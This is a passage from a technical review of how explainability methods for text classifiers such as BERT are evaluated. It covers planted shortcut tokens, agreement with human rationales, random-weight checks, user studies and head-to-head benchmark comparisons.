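The norm has no sign, but this may not matter much for debugging, since anyone who sees "#1" at the top of a heat map can look up its label in the training data.

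The results come from one training run per setting, on English texts with two classes. The figures for gradient times input could change considerably with another run if the sign of a token's score depends on details of the trained weights. The norm's lead is large and consistent, so another run is unlikely to change it much.

### The order changes with the model

Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The LSTM learned the shortcuts just as well as BERT, with at least 99.8% accuracy on the synthetic texts. The methods came out in a different order. These are averages over the nine settings:

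| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] or unknown-word baseline | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Gradient times input found the single token in the LSTM every time on all three datasets, but its precision was 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB. Testing only the single token would have missed this weakness. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, though they did not test this.

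How a method is configured matters as much as which method is chosen. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, discussed below, used the mean of the gradient and recovered planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to using the mean. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mean reached 0.41 in their own experiments, but the L2 norm would very probably have done much better.

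### From planted to natural shortcuts

An invented token that appears in one training example in six is easy for explainability methods to find, because it has no other meaning and the model learns its embedding only from examples that contain it. Real shortcuts are ordinary words, and they are rarer and less reliable.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, come closer to this by using actors' names in IMDB reviews. They edited training reviews so that a "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, replacing the original name with the "bad" actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Using the "good" actor's name in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified almost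 every review in which the name contradicted the text. When the names matched the label only 80% of the time and appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points.

Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "bad" actor's name or a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews. A good explanation method should give the two names clearly different scores. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did, as Bastings and colleagues also found for BERT. A new method that traces the effect of individual attention heads did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, and it needed one forward pass instead of 3,000. However, the model was GPT-2, a decoder, and the comparison left out the gradient norm, so it is still unknown whether the norm's success extends to ordinary words in an encoder.

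*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looks for shortcuts that were already in published datasets. Its method finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights words in them. For the harmless message "yo! that's sick", it could highlight the exclamation mark in the training example "shut up!", revealing that the model associates exclamation marks with abuse. The method sometimes found known shortcuts better than heat maps of the input did, and it also found some that nobody had reported. But when a method doesn't find a shortcut in natural data, the method may have failed, or the model may not have learned the shortcut.

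Madsen and colleagues make the more basic objection that the test's results can't be carried over to another model and dataset, because Bastings and colleagues themselves found that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Like ROAR, the test also examines a retrained model instead of the one in use.

This is a fair objection to the claim that the gradient norm is the best method in general, but a weaker one to the protocol, which a developer can repeat with the same architecture and data as the model in use. All the experiments by Bastings and colleagues together took 35 hours on Google's TPU processors, so repeating one of them should be feasible. The result would still describe a closely related model rather than the one in use. Yet if a method can't find a token that certainly decides the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. Success on a shortcut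 of one or two tokens is less informative than failure, because it doesn't show how the method handles a prediction that rests on twenty words.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike a tester who plants "#1", a developer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, for example in a task that predicts bone age from X-rays of children's hands. They compared models that relied on the added signal with clean models that did not.

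The heat maps highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. On a scale where 1 means identical to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, gradient maps of the same tagged images scored 0.65 for the bone-age model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the clean model, which ignored it. For photographs of dogs, the clean model's maps scored higher than the faulty model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

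Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps of images without a tag, which might be the only images a developer looks at if the tag is rare. They conclude that these maps don't reveal the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly, since the similarity of 0.37 for bone age is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer has no clean model to compare with, and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

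In one study, 200 participants, many of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a spurious signal. The median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with gradient heat maps, whether or not they had been warned about such signals. Only participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, the concept method, clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may reveal spurious correlations the user does not know about. It also proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation.

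All of this concerns images. Text is probably easier in one respect, because a heat map can highlight a word that the model uses as a shortcut, whereas a blurred background has no clear location. The other difficulties also apply to text. In the housing association example, the notes that clerks type after a phone call don't contain "portal", so no heat map of those notes can show that the model relies on that word. If a misleading name occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen heat maps has only about a one in four chance of seeing it.

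A method can also give a false alarm by ranking a strange token first when the model ignores it. Bastings and colleagues used their clean models only to check accuracy, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) create a known answer by changing existing words. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary form. A classifier has to tell the forms apart. In one version of the dataset, they changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". In the harder version, they changed only the words that refer to the subject and left "aunt" in place. The changed words are the right answer because no other word is associated with the label.

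The measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the changed words. If the scores for four words are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1 and the first two words are the right answer, mass accuracy is 0.9. The measure doesn't penalize an explanation for missing the second word, since the model may need only one of the two.

Wilming and colleagues trained BERT in several ways, from replacing only the output layer to fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy was 98.7% to 99.8% on the easier version and 90.2% to 98.8% on the harder one. Integrated gradients consistently did best among the explanation methods, and LIME and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values were also near the top. But in the harder version, most methods placed less than a quarter of their attribution on the changed words.

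The measure may partly explain why a different method wins. Suppose one word in a six-word sentence was changed, and it has a gradient norm of 3 while the other five have norms of 1. The changed word ranks first, so precision is 1, but mass accuracy is 3/8. Gradient norms are rarely close to zero for any word, so this method spreads its attribution widely, which lowers its mass accuracy.

A baseline that ignores the model beat all the explanation methods. It scores each word by how strongly the word varies with the label across the dataset. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that this happened because they define the right answer from the data, so a word counts as correct if it is associated with the label, whether or not the model used it.

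That limits GECOBench as a test of faithfulness. In the harder version, a model may use "aunt" to determine that a nearby "her" does not refer to the subject. A faithful explanation that highlights "aunt" then loses points because the word is not associated with the label. Bastings and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with their two checks, but GECOBench has no equivalent check that the model relies only on the changed words.

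The benchmark gives stronger evidence that pre-training can affect explanation scores. On the easier version, mass accuracy was higher when Wilming and colleagues retrained or fine-tuned BERT's embeddings but left its attention layers unchanged, even though the model's classification accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the difference to gender associations that BERT learned in pre-training, such as a link between "kitchen" and women. If they are right, some of the highlights on unchanged words may accurately reflect the model's bias. A small attention model trained only on their sentences scored higher with almost every method, and gradient times input scored highest on that model.

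### Random weights

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, which should change the heat map. If the map looks the same as before, it can't reflect much of what the model had learned. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions on four datasets.

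Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens from two heat maps by their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For a 20-token sentence, each set has five tokens, and if four are the same the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Two random rankings would average about 0.14. The first column below shows the similarity between heat maps from a trained model and from one whose output layers were replaced by random ones. The second shows the similarity for two trained models that differ only in the random starting values of those layers.

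| Method | Trained and random | Trained and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.29 | 0.65 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from a partly random one, and even it failed for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the similarity was 0.85. All the gradient methods here used the L2 norm, so the method that was best at finding planted tokens in BERT produced nearly the same highlights when the output layer was meaningless.

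The two findings are compatible. Zafar and colleagues randomized only the layers on top of the encoder, so the encoder kept its trained weights. The gradient norm mainly reflects how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, regardless of direction. If fine-tuning has made the encoder's output highly sensitive to "#1", the norm for that token will be large with almost any output layer. The norm can therefore identify an influential token while revealing little about how the classifier uses it. Randomizing the encoder too would be a harder test, which Zafar and colleagues leave to future work.

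They also report that explanations of the partly random model did better than random rankings in tests that removed the top-scored tokens, and they count this as a failure. It is hard to see why, since a random output layer still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

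*More Than Words* (2021) repeats both comparisons with whole sentences as the units of explanation. With SHAP, sentence scores distinguished trained from untrained models better than token scores did in 10 of 12 cases, but integrated gradients did not show the same improvement.

The problem also affects explanations based on a model's internal features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of decoders, and on copies with random weights. It measures how well a short description of each feature predicts the texts in which that feature is active. The scores for trained and random models were far closer to each other than to those of a control designed to perform at chance. A feature with a clear description may therefore reflect patterns in the text that survive even in a random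 network. A researcher would need to make the same comparison on BERT before concluding that BERT had learned such a feature.

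## Testing plausibility with human annotations and human users

The cheapest way to measure plausibility is to compare an explanation's heat map with words that people have already marked. Annotators read a text and mark the words that justify its label, which together are called the human rationale. Researchers can then score any number of explanation methods against the same rationales without recruiting more people. But the rationales depend on the annotators' instructions and software, and two careful annotators often choose different words.

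### Who marked the words

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) added rationales to a set of 2,000 film reviews, now usually called Movie Reviews. One of the three, working alone, annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of eight or nine phrases in each. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the most important phrases that would tell someone to see or avoid the film, without going out of their way to mark everything.

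Each text in *e-SNLI* is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote a justification. Each training pair had one annotator, and each validation and test pair had three.

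The rules for highlighting depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for contradictions and at least one in the first sentence for entailments. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. If a model relies on a word in the first sentence of a neutral pair, an explanation that correctly highlights that word will lose points, because workers were not allowed to highlight it. Workers were also encouraged to skip parts that the two sentences share, although a model may well use this repetition.

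In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They tried out 621 Mechanical Turk workers and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label, though they had not always chosen that label themselves. Posts labelled normal have no marked words.

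The fourth dataset comes from *Tweet Sentiment Extraction*, a competition to find the word or phrase that best supports a tweet's sentiment label. The organizers took the phrases from the data platform Figure Eight. They released the phrases only for the 27,478 training tweets, so *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) splits these tweets into new training, validation and test sets.

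### How far annotators agree

To check agreement on Movie Reviews, Zaidan and colleagues had four people mark the same 100 reviews. On average, they marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review. Two phrases counted as a match if they overlapped at all. By this lenient standard, one paid student matched 42% of a second paid student's phrases. The second student matched 70% of the first's, mainly because the second marked about twice as many.

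Annotators marked four phrases as evidence for opposite labels. For example, one annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another marked part of it as criticism.

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) studied how people mark evidence by asking 332 people to label the same ten film reviews. Most also marked the words that supported their label. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha for the labels was 1 on six reviews and at least 0.8 on the other four. Alpha for the marked words was only 0.28 to 0.35 in the groups that marked evidence for their own label in the standard interface, even among people with the same instructions.

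How much text participants marked depended heavily on the software and only slightly on the wording of the instructions. With the same instructions, the median participant marked 14.2% of the words when they could drag across a phrase and 5.7% when they had to click each word. People who could drag tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark "worst movie". Those who had to click and were asked for words instead of phrases tended to mark only "worst". A method that ranks "worst" first would match the one-word rationale perfectly, but to match the full phrase it would also have to rank "I" and "have" near the top.

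Published agreement figures vary widely, partly because researchers calculate them differently:

| Texts | How agreement was measured | Agreement on marked words |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Krippendorff's alpha, two people checking words chosen by a language model | 0.84 |
| e-SNLI | Cohen's kappa, each person against the majority of three | 0.74 |
| Movie Reviews | Cohen's kappa, each person against the majority of two | 0.71 |
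| HateXplain | Krippendorff's alpha, three people | 0.49 |
| Ten film reviews | Krippendorff's alpha, 18 people per group | 0.28–0.35 |

Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance. The two kappa figures come from DeYoung and colleagues, who hired new annotators for Movie Reviews and asked them to mark all the evidence. Both figures are probably too high, because each annotator is compared with a majority that includes their own marks. With two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word, so neither can have missed a word in the majority. This fits the reported recall of 0.99 for Movie Reviews. Precision was 0.69, so about three in ten of the words that one annotator marked were not in the majority.

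The SST-2 figure, from Mihaila, is instead high because the two people verified words that a language model had proposed, which made it easier for them to agree than if each had chosen words independently.

The HateXplain figure comes from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gives 0.42 for agreement on the labels. Mathew and colleagues report 0.46, apparently also for the labels, but Mihaila cites this number as agreement on the marked words. Muscato and colleagues object to the usual practice of keeping only words that most annotators marked. If three people each mark a different word, a majority vote leaves no rationale. Muscato and colleagues also test a version that grades each word's importance using all the annotators' marks.

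Some of HateXplain's labels may be wrong too. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new classifier disagreed with the labels, and found problems in 335 of them. The reviewed posts are not a random sample, but those 335 make up about 17% of the 1,922 posts in the test set. When a post has the wrong label, the marked words justify that label, or no words are marked if the label is "normal".

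### Average precision and token overlap

Average precision scores a ranking of words against a rationale. Let R be the number of marked words, and let k_j be the position in the ranking at which the j-th of them appears. At that position, j of the first k_j words are correct, so the precision is j / k_j. The score is the average over all the marked words:

AP = (1/R) Σ_j j / k_j

Suppose the rationale for "a slow and clumsy film" consists of "slow" and "clumsy", and a method ranks these words first and third. The precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so AP = (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average AP over all the texts in a test set.

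Token F1 requires a cut-off, because it compares two sets of words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected words that people marked, and recall, the share of marked words that the method selected. In the example, selecting the top two words gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. Selecting the top three gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. If the method had ranked "clumsy" last instead of third, the F1 for the top two would still be 0.5, but average precision would fall to (1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70.

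A stricter measure, IOU F1, counts an explanation as a match only if the words it shares with the rationale make up more than half of all the words in either. In the example, the top two words fail because only one of the three words in either set is shared, while the top three pass because two of the three are shared. Scores for the same explanation can therefore differ widely between measures. For attention weights from BERT on HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues report an IOU F1 of 0.13 and a token F1 of 0.50. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, was 0.78.

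None of these scores means much without knowing what a random ranking would get. This depends on the length of the text and how much of it people marked. The last column below is calculated for a text of average length:

| Dataset | Words or tokens per text | Marked | Share marked | AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% | 0.07 |
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | 0.28 |
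| HateXplain | 23.4 | 5.5 | 23% | 0.33 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% | 0.56 |

A MAP of 0.5 would be excellent on Movie Reviews, but on the tweets it would be worse than chance.

### Why agreement with people does not show faithfulness

The housing association's classifier relied on "portal", while staff would have marked "leaking" and "baby". A tool that ranks the staff's two words first gets an average precision of 1, even though it is unfaithful. A faithful tool ranks "portal" first, so the staff's words can rank no higher than second and third, and its average precision is at most (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. When a model relies on a spurious word, a faithful tool can be expected to lose plausibility points for reporting it.

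This can easily happen with e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model given only the second sentence of each pair predicts the label correctly 67% of the time, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A faithful explanation of that model gives every word in the first sentence a score of zero. But annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence of every contradiction, so the explanation can't fully match their rationale.

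Words that annotators did not mark can also help a model classify correctly. Zaidan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on film reviews with the marked rationales removed, and others on the rationales alone. Both kinds did worse than a classifier trained on the complete reviews, so the unmarked text also contained useful evidence. A faithful explanation of a good classifier may therefore include unmarked words.

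Wrong predictions cause a further problem. If BERT classifies a positive review as negative because of the word "dull", a faithful explanation highlights "dull", but annotators will have marked the praise. Atanasova and colleagues compute the scores for the correct label even when the model predicts another one. This makes the comparison with the annotators' rationale fairer, but the explanation is then for a label the model did not predict. The researchers acknowledge that agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean that the scores explain the prediction, and treat agreement as a sign that users would find the explanation easier to understand.

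### Do faithfulness and plausibility conflict?

An explanation method could score well on both faithfulness and plausibility if the model relies on the same words as people do. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) looked for a conflict between the two in BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both models to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, the intent of requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS), and the topic of newsgroup posts (20Newsgroups). They then compared six explanation methods on 78 to 194 texts for each combination of model and task.

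The comparison used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. GPT-4 received each text with its label and ranked the words by their contribution. On samples of 74 to 86 texts from SST-2 and SNIPS, its rankings had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one language-processing researcher. This is good agreement, but other people might well have ranked the words differently.

Lu and Ma then ran deletion tests on the six methods and on GPT-4's own choices. These are the comprehensiveness scores for 20Newsgroups, where higher is better:

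| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 had no access to the models' internals, yet its choices beat those of four methods that did. This is probably because the classifiers mostly relied on words a reader would expect, such as "voice" and "chips" in a post about electronics, so GPT-4 could often guess them from the topic. The methods ranked similarly on SST-2, but GPT-4 did only moderately well on SNIPS.

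The evidence on plausibility is weaker. The methods' complete rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Lu and Ma emphasize that Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on SST-2 and SNIPS, but the texts averaged only 7 to 9 words. Three of the four combinations averaged 7.4 words, and at that length two random choices of four words would overlap by about 54%.

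They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can be complementary. That is reasonable for models that use sensible evidence, but none of their models had a planted shortcut, so they did not test cases where the two should conflict. Shapley values and LIME hide words, as the deletion tests do, which may have raised their faithfulness scores.

The earlier results of DeYoung and colleagues show that the answer depends on the dataset. They tested three methods on a classifier that combined BERT with a recurrent network. Each cell gives agreement with human rationales, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, followed by comprehensiveness:

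| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.22 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| e-SNLI | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.44 |

The two measures rank the methods in exactly opposite orders on the first three datasets, but in the same order on e-SNLI. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, also found that different methods scored best for plausibility and for faithfulness on Movie Reviews.

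Developers can also train a model to produce plausible scores. Muscato and colleagues tested a method that trains BERT's attention weights to match the words people marked in HateXplain. The trained weights reached a token F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary BERT of Mathew and colleagues. Comprehensiveness was slightly worse (0.42 against 0.45) and sufficiency slightly better (−0.01 against 0.06). The highlights matched people's much more closely, but there was little sign that they had become more faithful.

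### What highlights do for users

An explanation might match the annotators' marks and still be useless to the person reading it. Asking people to rate explanations does not establish whether they are useful. Atanasova and colleagues note that raters often disagree and mostly judge what seems reasonable to them. Dhaini and colleagues surveyed 20 people in 2025, but asked about the usability of the team's benchmarking software, not whether explanations improved decisions.

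A better test is whether people who have seen explanations can predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants predict a model's output for new inputs and altered versions of inputs. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on film reviews and tables of data. LIME clearly helped with the tables, but not with the reviews. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

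In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora and colleagues (2022) gave participants a more active task. They had to edit hotel reviews to make classifiers that separate genuine reviews from fake ones less confident. Some participants saw highlighted words during training, but none saw highlights while being tested. With a BERT classifier, participants who had seen common explanations of individual predictions did no better than those who had seen no explanation. Participants did better when the highlights came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT across the whole dataset. The linear model gives each word one fixed weight, which is probably easier to learn and apply to a new review than scores that change with every sentence.

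In the 136-person experiment by Pafla and colleagues, participants preferred human heat maps to computed ones. Forty other people had produced the human explanations beforehand, and their highlights overlapped little with the computed ones. The experiment also tested whether explanations help people notice errors. Half of the answers were wrong, and in some conditions participants saw a written explanation or no explanation instead of a heat map.

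Participants' performance did not differ significantly between conditions. The maps from integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest average performance. Participants who trusted the system less and liked its explanations less generally did better. This is partly because half the answers in the study were wrong, which made distrust useful. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same distrust would probably cause mistakes.

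Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare a heat map with their own idea of which words are relevant, and trust the answer if the two match. A plausible map can then make a wrong answer more convincing. They cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a prediction, whether or not it was correct. They also cite a review that found only nine studies with suitable controls among hundreds. In those nine, adding explanations to the system's predictions did not, on average, significantly improve people's decisions.

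People can also misread a heat map that is entirely faithful. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed people text coloured by each word's importance to a model, then asked them how important each word had been. Their answers still depended on irrelevant properties such as word length. In a 2023 follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, the colour of neighbouring words also changed how important a word seemed, and the effect depended on whether the words formed a phrase. Schuff and colleagues reduced some of the distortion by adjusting the colours to compensate, and also tried bar charts in place of heat maps.

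## Which method wins in head-to-head comparisons

Some studies run many explanation methods on the same models and texts, score them on several properties and name an overall winner. The two broadest such comparisons for encoders, from 2020 and 2025, both cover BERT and the tweets from *Tweet Sentiment Extraction*, and both include LIME and gradient times input. On those tweets, gradient times input scores far above LIME in the 2020 study, but the 2025 study finds the reverse, also by a wide margin.

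### The 2020 comparison

Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and the tweets. They also trained an LSTM and a convolutional network, which reads a text through short sliding windows. They trained five versions of each model with different random seeds.

They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients wherever they pass through a ReLU unit. For each of the three gradient methods, they tried both the L2 norm and the mean as the reduction. They scored every version on five properties:

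- Agreement with people is the mean average precision against the words that annotators marked.
- Faithfulness comes from a deletion test that masks the top-scored tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, and measures the fall in the model's performance.
- Confidence indication is how well the scores predict the model's confidence. A logistic regression receives the differences between a text's scores for the predicted class and for the other classes, and tries to estimate the predicted probability.
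- Rationale consistency compares two models on the same text. If their internal activations are similar, their explanations should be similar too, so the measure is the rank correlation between the two kinds of difference. Some of the models compared have random, untrained weights.
- Dataset consistency applies the same idea to pairs of texts in one model. Half of the 4,000 pairs per dataset have high word overlap.

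Atanasova and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. For BERT, the averages were

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
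| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Gradient methods with the L2 norm won seven of the nine combinations of model and task. LIME won the other two, which were BERT on e-SNLI and the convolutional network on the tweets. On Movie Reviews, random scores reached 0.517, higher than both occlusion and sampled Shapley values, so an average near 0.5 on that dataset doesn't show that a method is good.

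### Two methods called gradient times input

On the tweets, gradient times input scored 0.754 with the L2 norm and 0.307 with the mean. These are two different methods. Both multiply the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, which gives 768 products per token. The mean of these products is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding divided by 768, so it ranks the tokens exactly as ordinary gradient times input does. The L2 norm doesn't depend on the signs of the products, so positive and negative products can't cancel.

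The version of gradient times input that did well in 2020 was therefore the unsigned one. The ordinary version did worse than LIME, occlusion and sampled Shapley values on both e-SNLI and the tweets.

Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. That can't be the whole reason, because the plain gradient did about as well with the mean as with the norm. That result is surprising, because the mean of the gradient did badly at finding planted shortcuts in BERT.

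BERT uses GELU instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation has nothing to discard and should produce the same gradients as the plain method. The two methods do score almost the same with the L2 norm, but with the mean, the plain gradient scores 0.707 on the tweets and guided backpropagation only 0.287. The most likely explanation is that the software took the absolute value of each coordinate of the plain gradient before averaging, which would make that mean unsigned, like the L2 norm. If so, the successful gradient versions in this study are exactly the ones that ignore signs.

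### Where the other methods lost points

Occlusion did poorly here, although its signed version was the best standard method in the deletion tests on RoBERTa with masked fine-tuning. One difference is that Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with a value of zero to compute the occlusion scores, but with a mask token in the deletion test. Another is that their BERT models had ordinary fine-tuning, which makes outputs for masked text less reliable.

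Text length probably matters as well. The texts in Movie Reviews average 835 tokens, and hiding one word in a text that long rarely changes the output much. On these reviews, occlusion's agreement with people was 0.091, barely above the 0.079 of a random ranking, while the plain gradient reached 0.188.

The methods that hide words did best on confidence indication, as expected, because their scores are differences in the model's confidence. The L2 norm of the gradients can be useless for this purpose. In a two-class model, the gradients of the two probabilities are opposites, so their norms are equal and the difference between the classes is zero for every text.

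The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. LIME needed about 570 times as many calculations as the plain gradient on the tweets, and sampled Shapley values needed about 4,500 times as many on Movie Reviews.

### The 2025 comparison

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, tested LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, LRP and attention weights. They fine-tuned five encoders on IMDB reviews and tweets. The encoders ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge, which they list at 1.5 billion. The other three were BERT-base, BERT-large and the multilingual XLM-R large.

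The comparison used four metrics. Human agreement compares each method's ranking of words with rankings by three machine-learning experts, on 100 random texts from each dataset. Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small edit to the text, such as masking a word or replacing it with a synonym, so lower is better. Consistency compares explanations with attention weights across two models trained with different seeds. Contrastivity measures how much the explanations for two classes differ.

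These are the results for DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDB:

| Method | Human agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9685 | 0.0092 | 0.9895 | 0.5766 |
| SHAP | 0.6625 | 0.2139 | 0.9775 | 0.5448 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6497 | 0.0367 | −0.9749 | 0.3641 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3133 | 0.3012 | 0.9799 | 0.3942 |
| LRP | 0.1984 | 0.9124 | 0.9887 | 0.9371 |
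| Attention | 0.0653 | 0.0073 | 0.9999 | 0.0384 |

LIME led on human agreement in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and attention led on robustness and consistency in all ten. LRP led on contrastivity in eight, and LIME led in the other two, which used the smaller BERT. Mersha and colleagues conclude that LIME is a reliable choice overall, that attention suits applications that need stability, and that LRP suits tasks where the contrast between classes matters.

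None of the four metrics directly tests whether the highlighted words affected the prediction, as a deletion test would, so LIME could win without being faithful. The metrics also have other weaknesses.

### An unusually strict measure of agreement

The human agreement metric is a form of average precision that counts a word only if the method ranks it the same as the experts do. In an example by Mersha and colleagues, a method that finds the same five words as the experts but swaps the last two scores 0.6, whereas ordinary average precision would give it 1.

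LIME's score of 0.9685 is very hard to reach under this definition. With lists of five words, the smallest possible mistake is a wrong word in last place, which lowers the score by 0.2. To average 0.9685 over 100 reviews, LIME would have to reproduce the experts' words in exactly the right order for at least 85 of them. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, people who marked evidence in film reviews agreed only modestly on which words to mark, even though they didn't have to rank them. LIME's rankings also vary between runs. The calculation may have been more lenient than the published definition, or the experts may have ranked words in a way that happened to suit LIME. Mersha and colleagues report no figure for agreement among the three experts.

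### Robustness and the size of the scores

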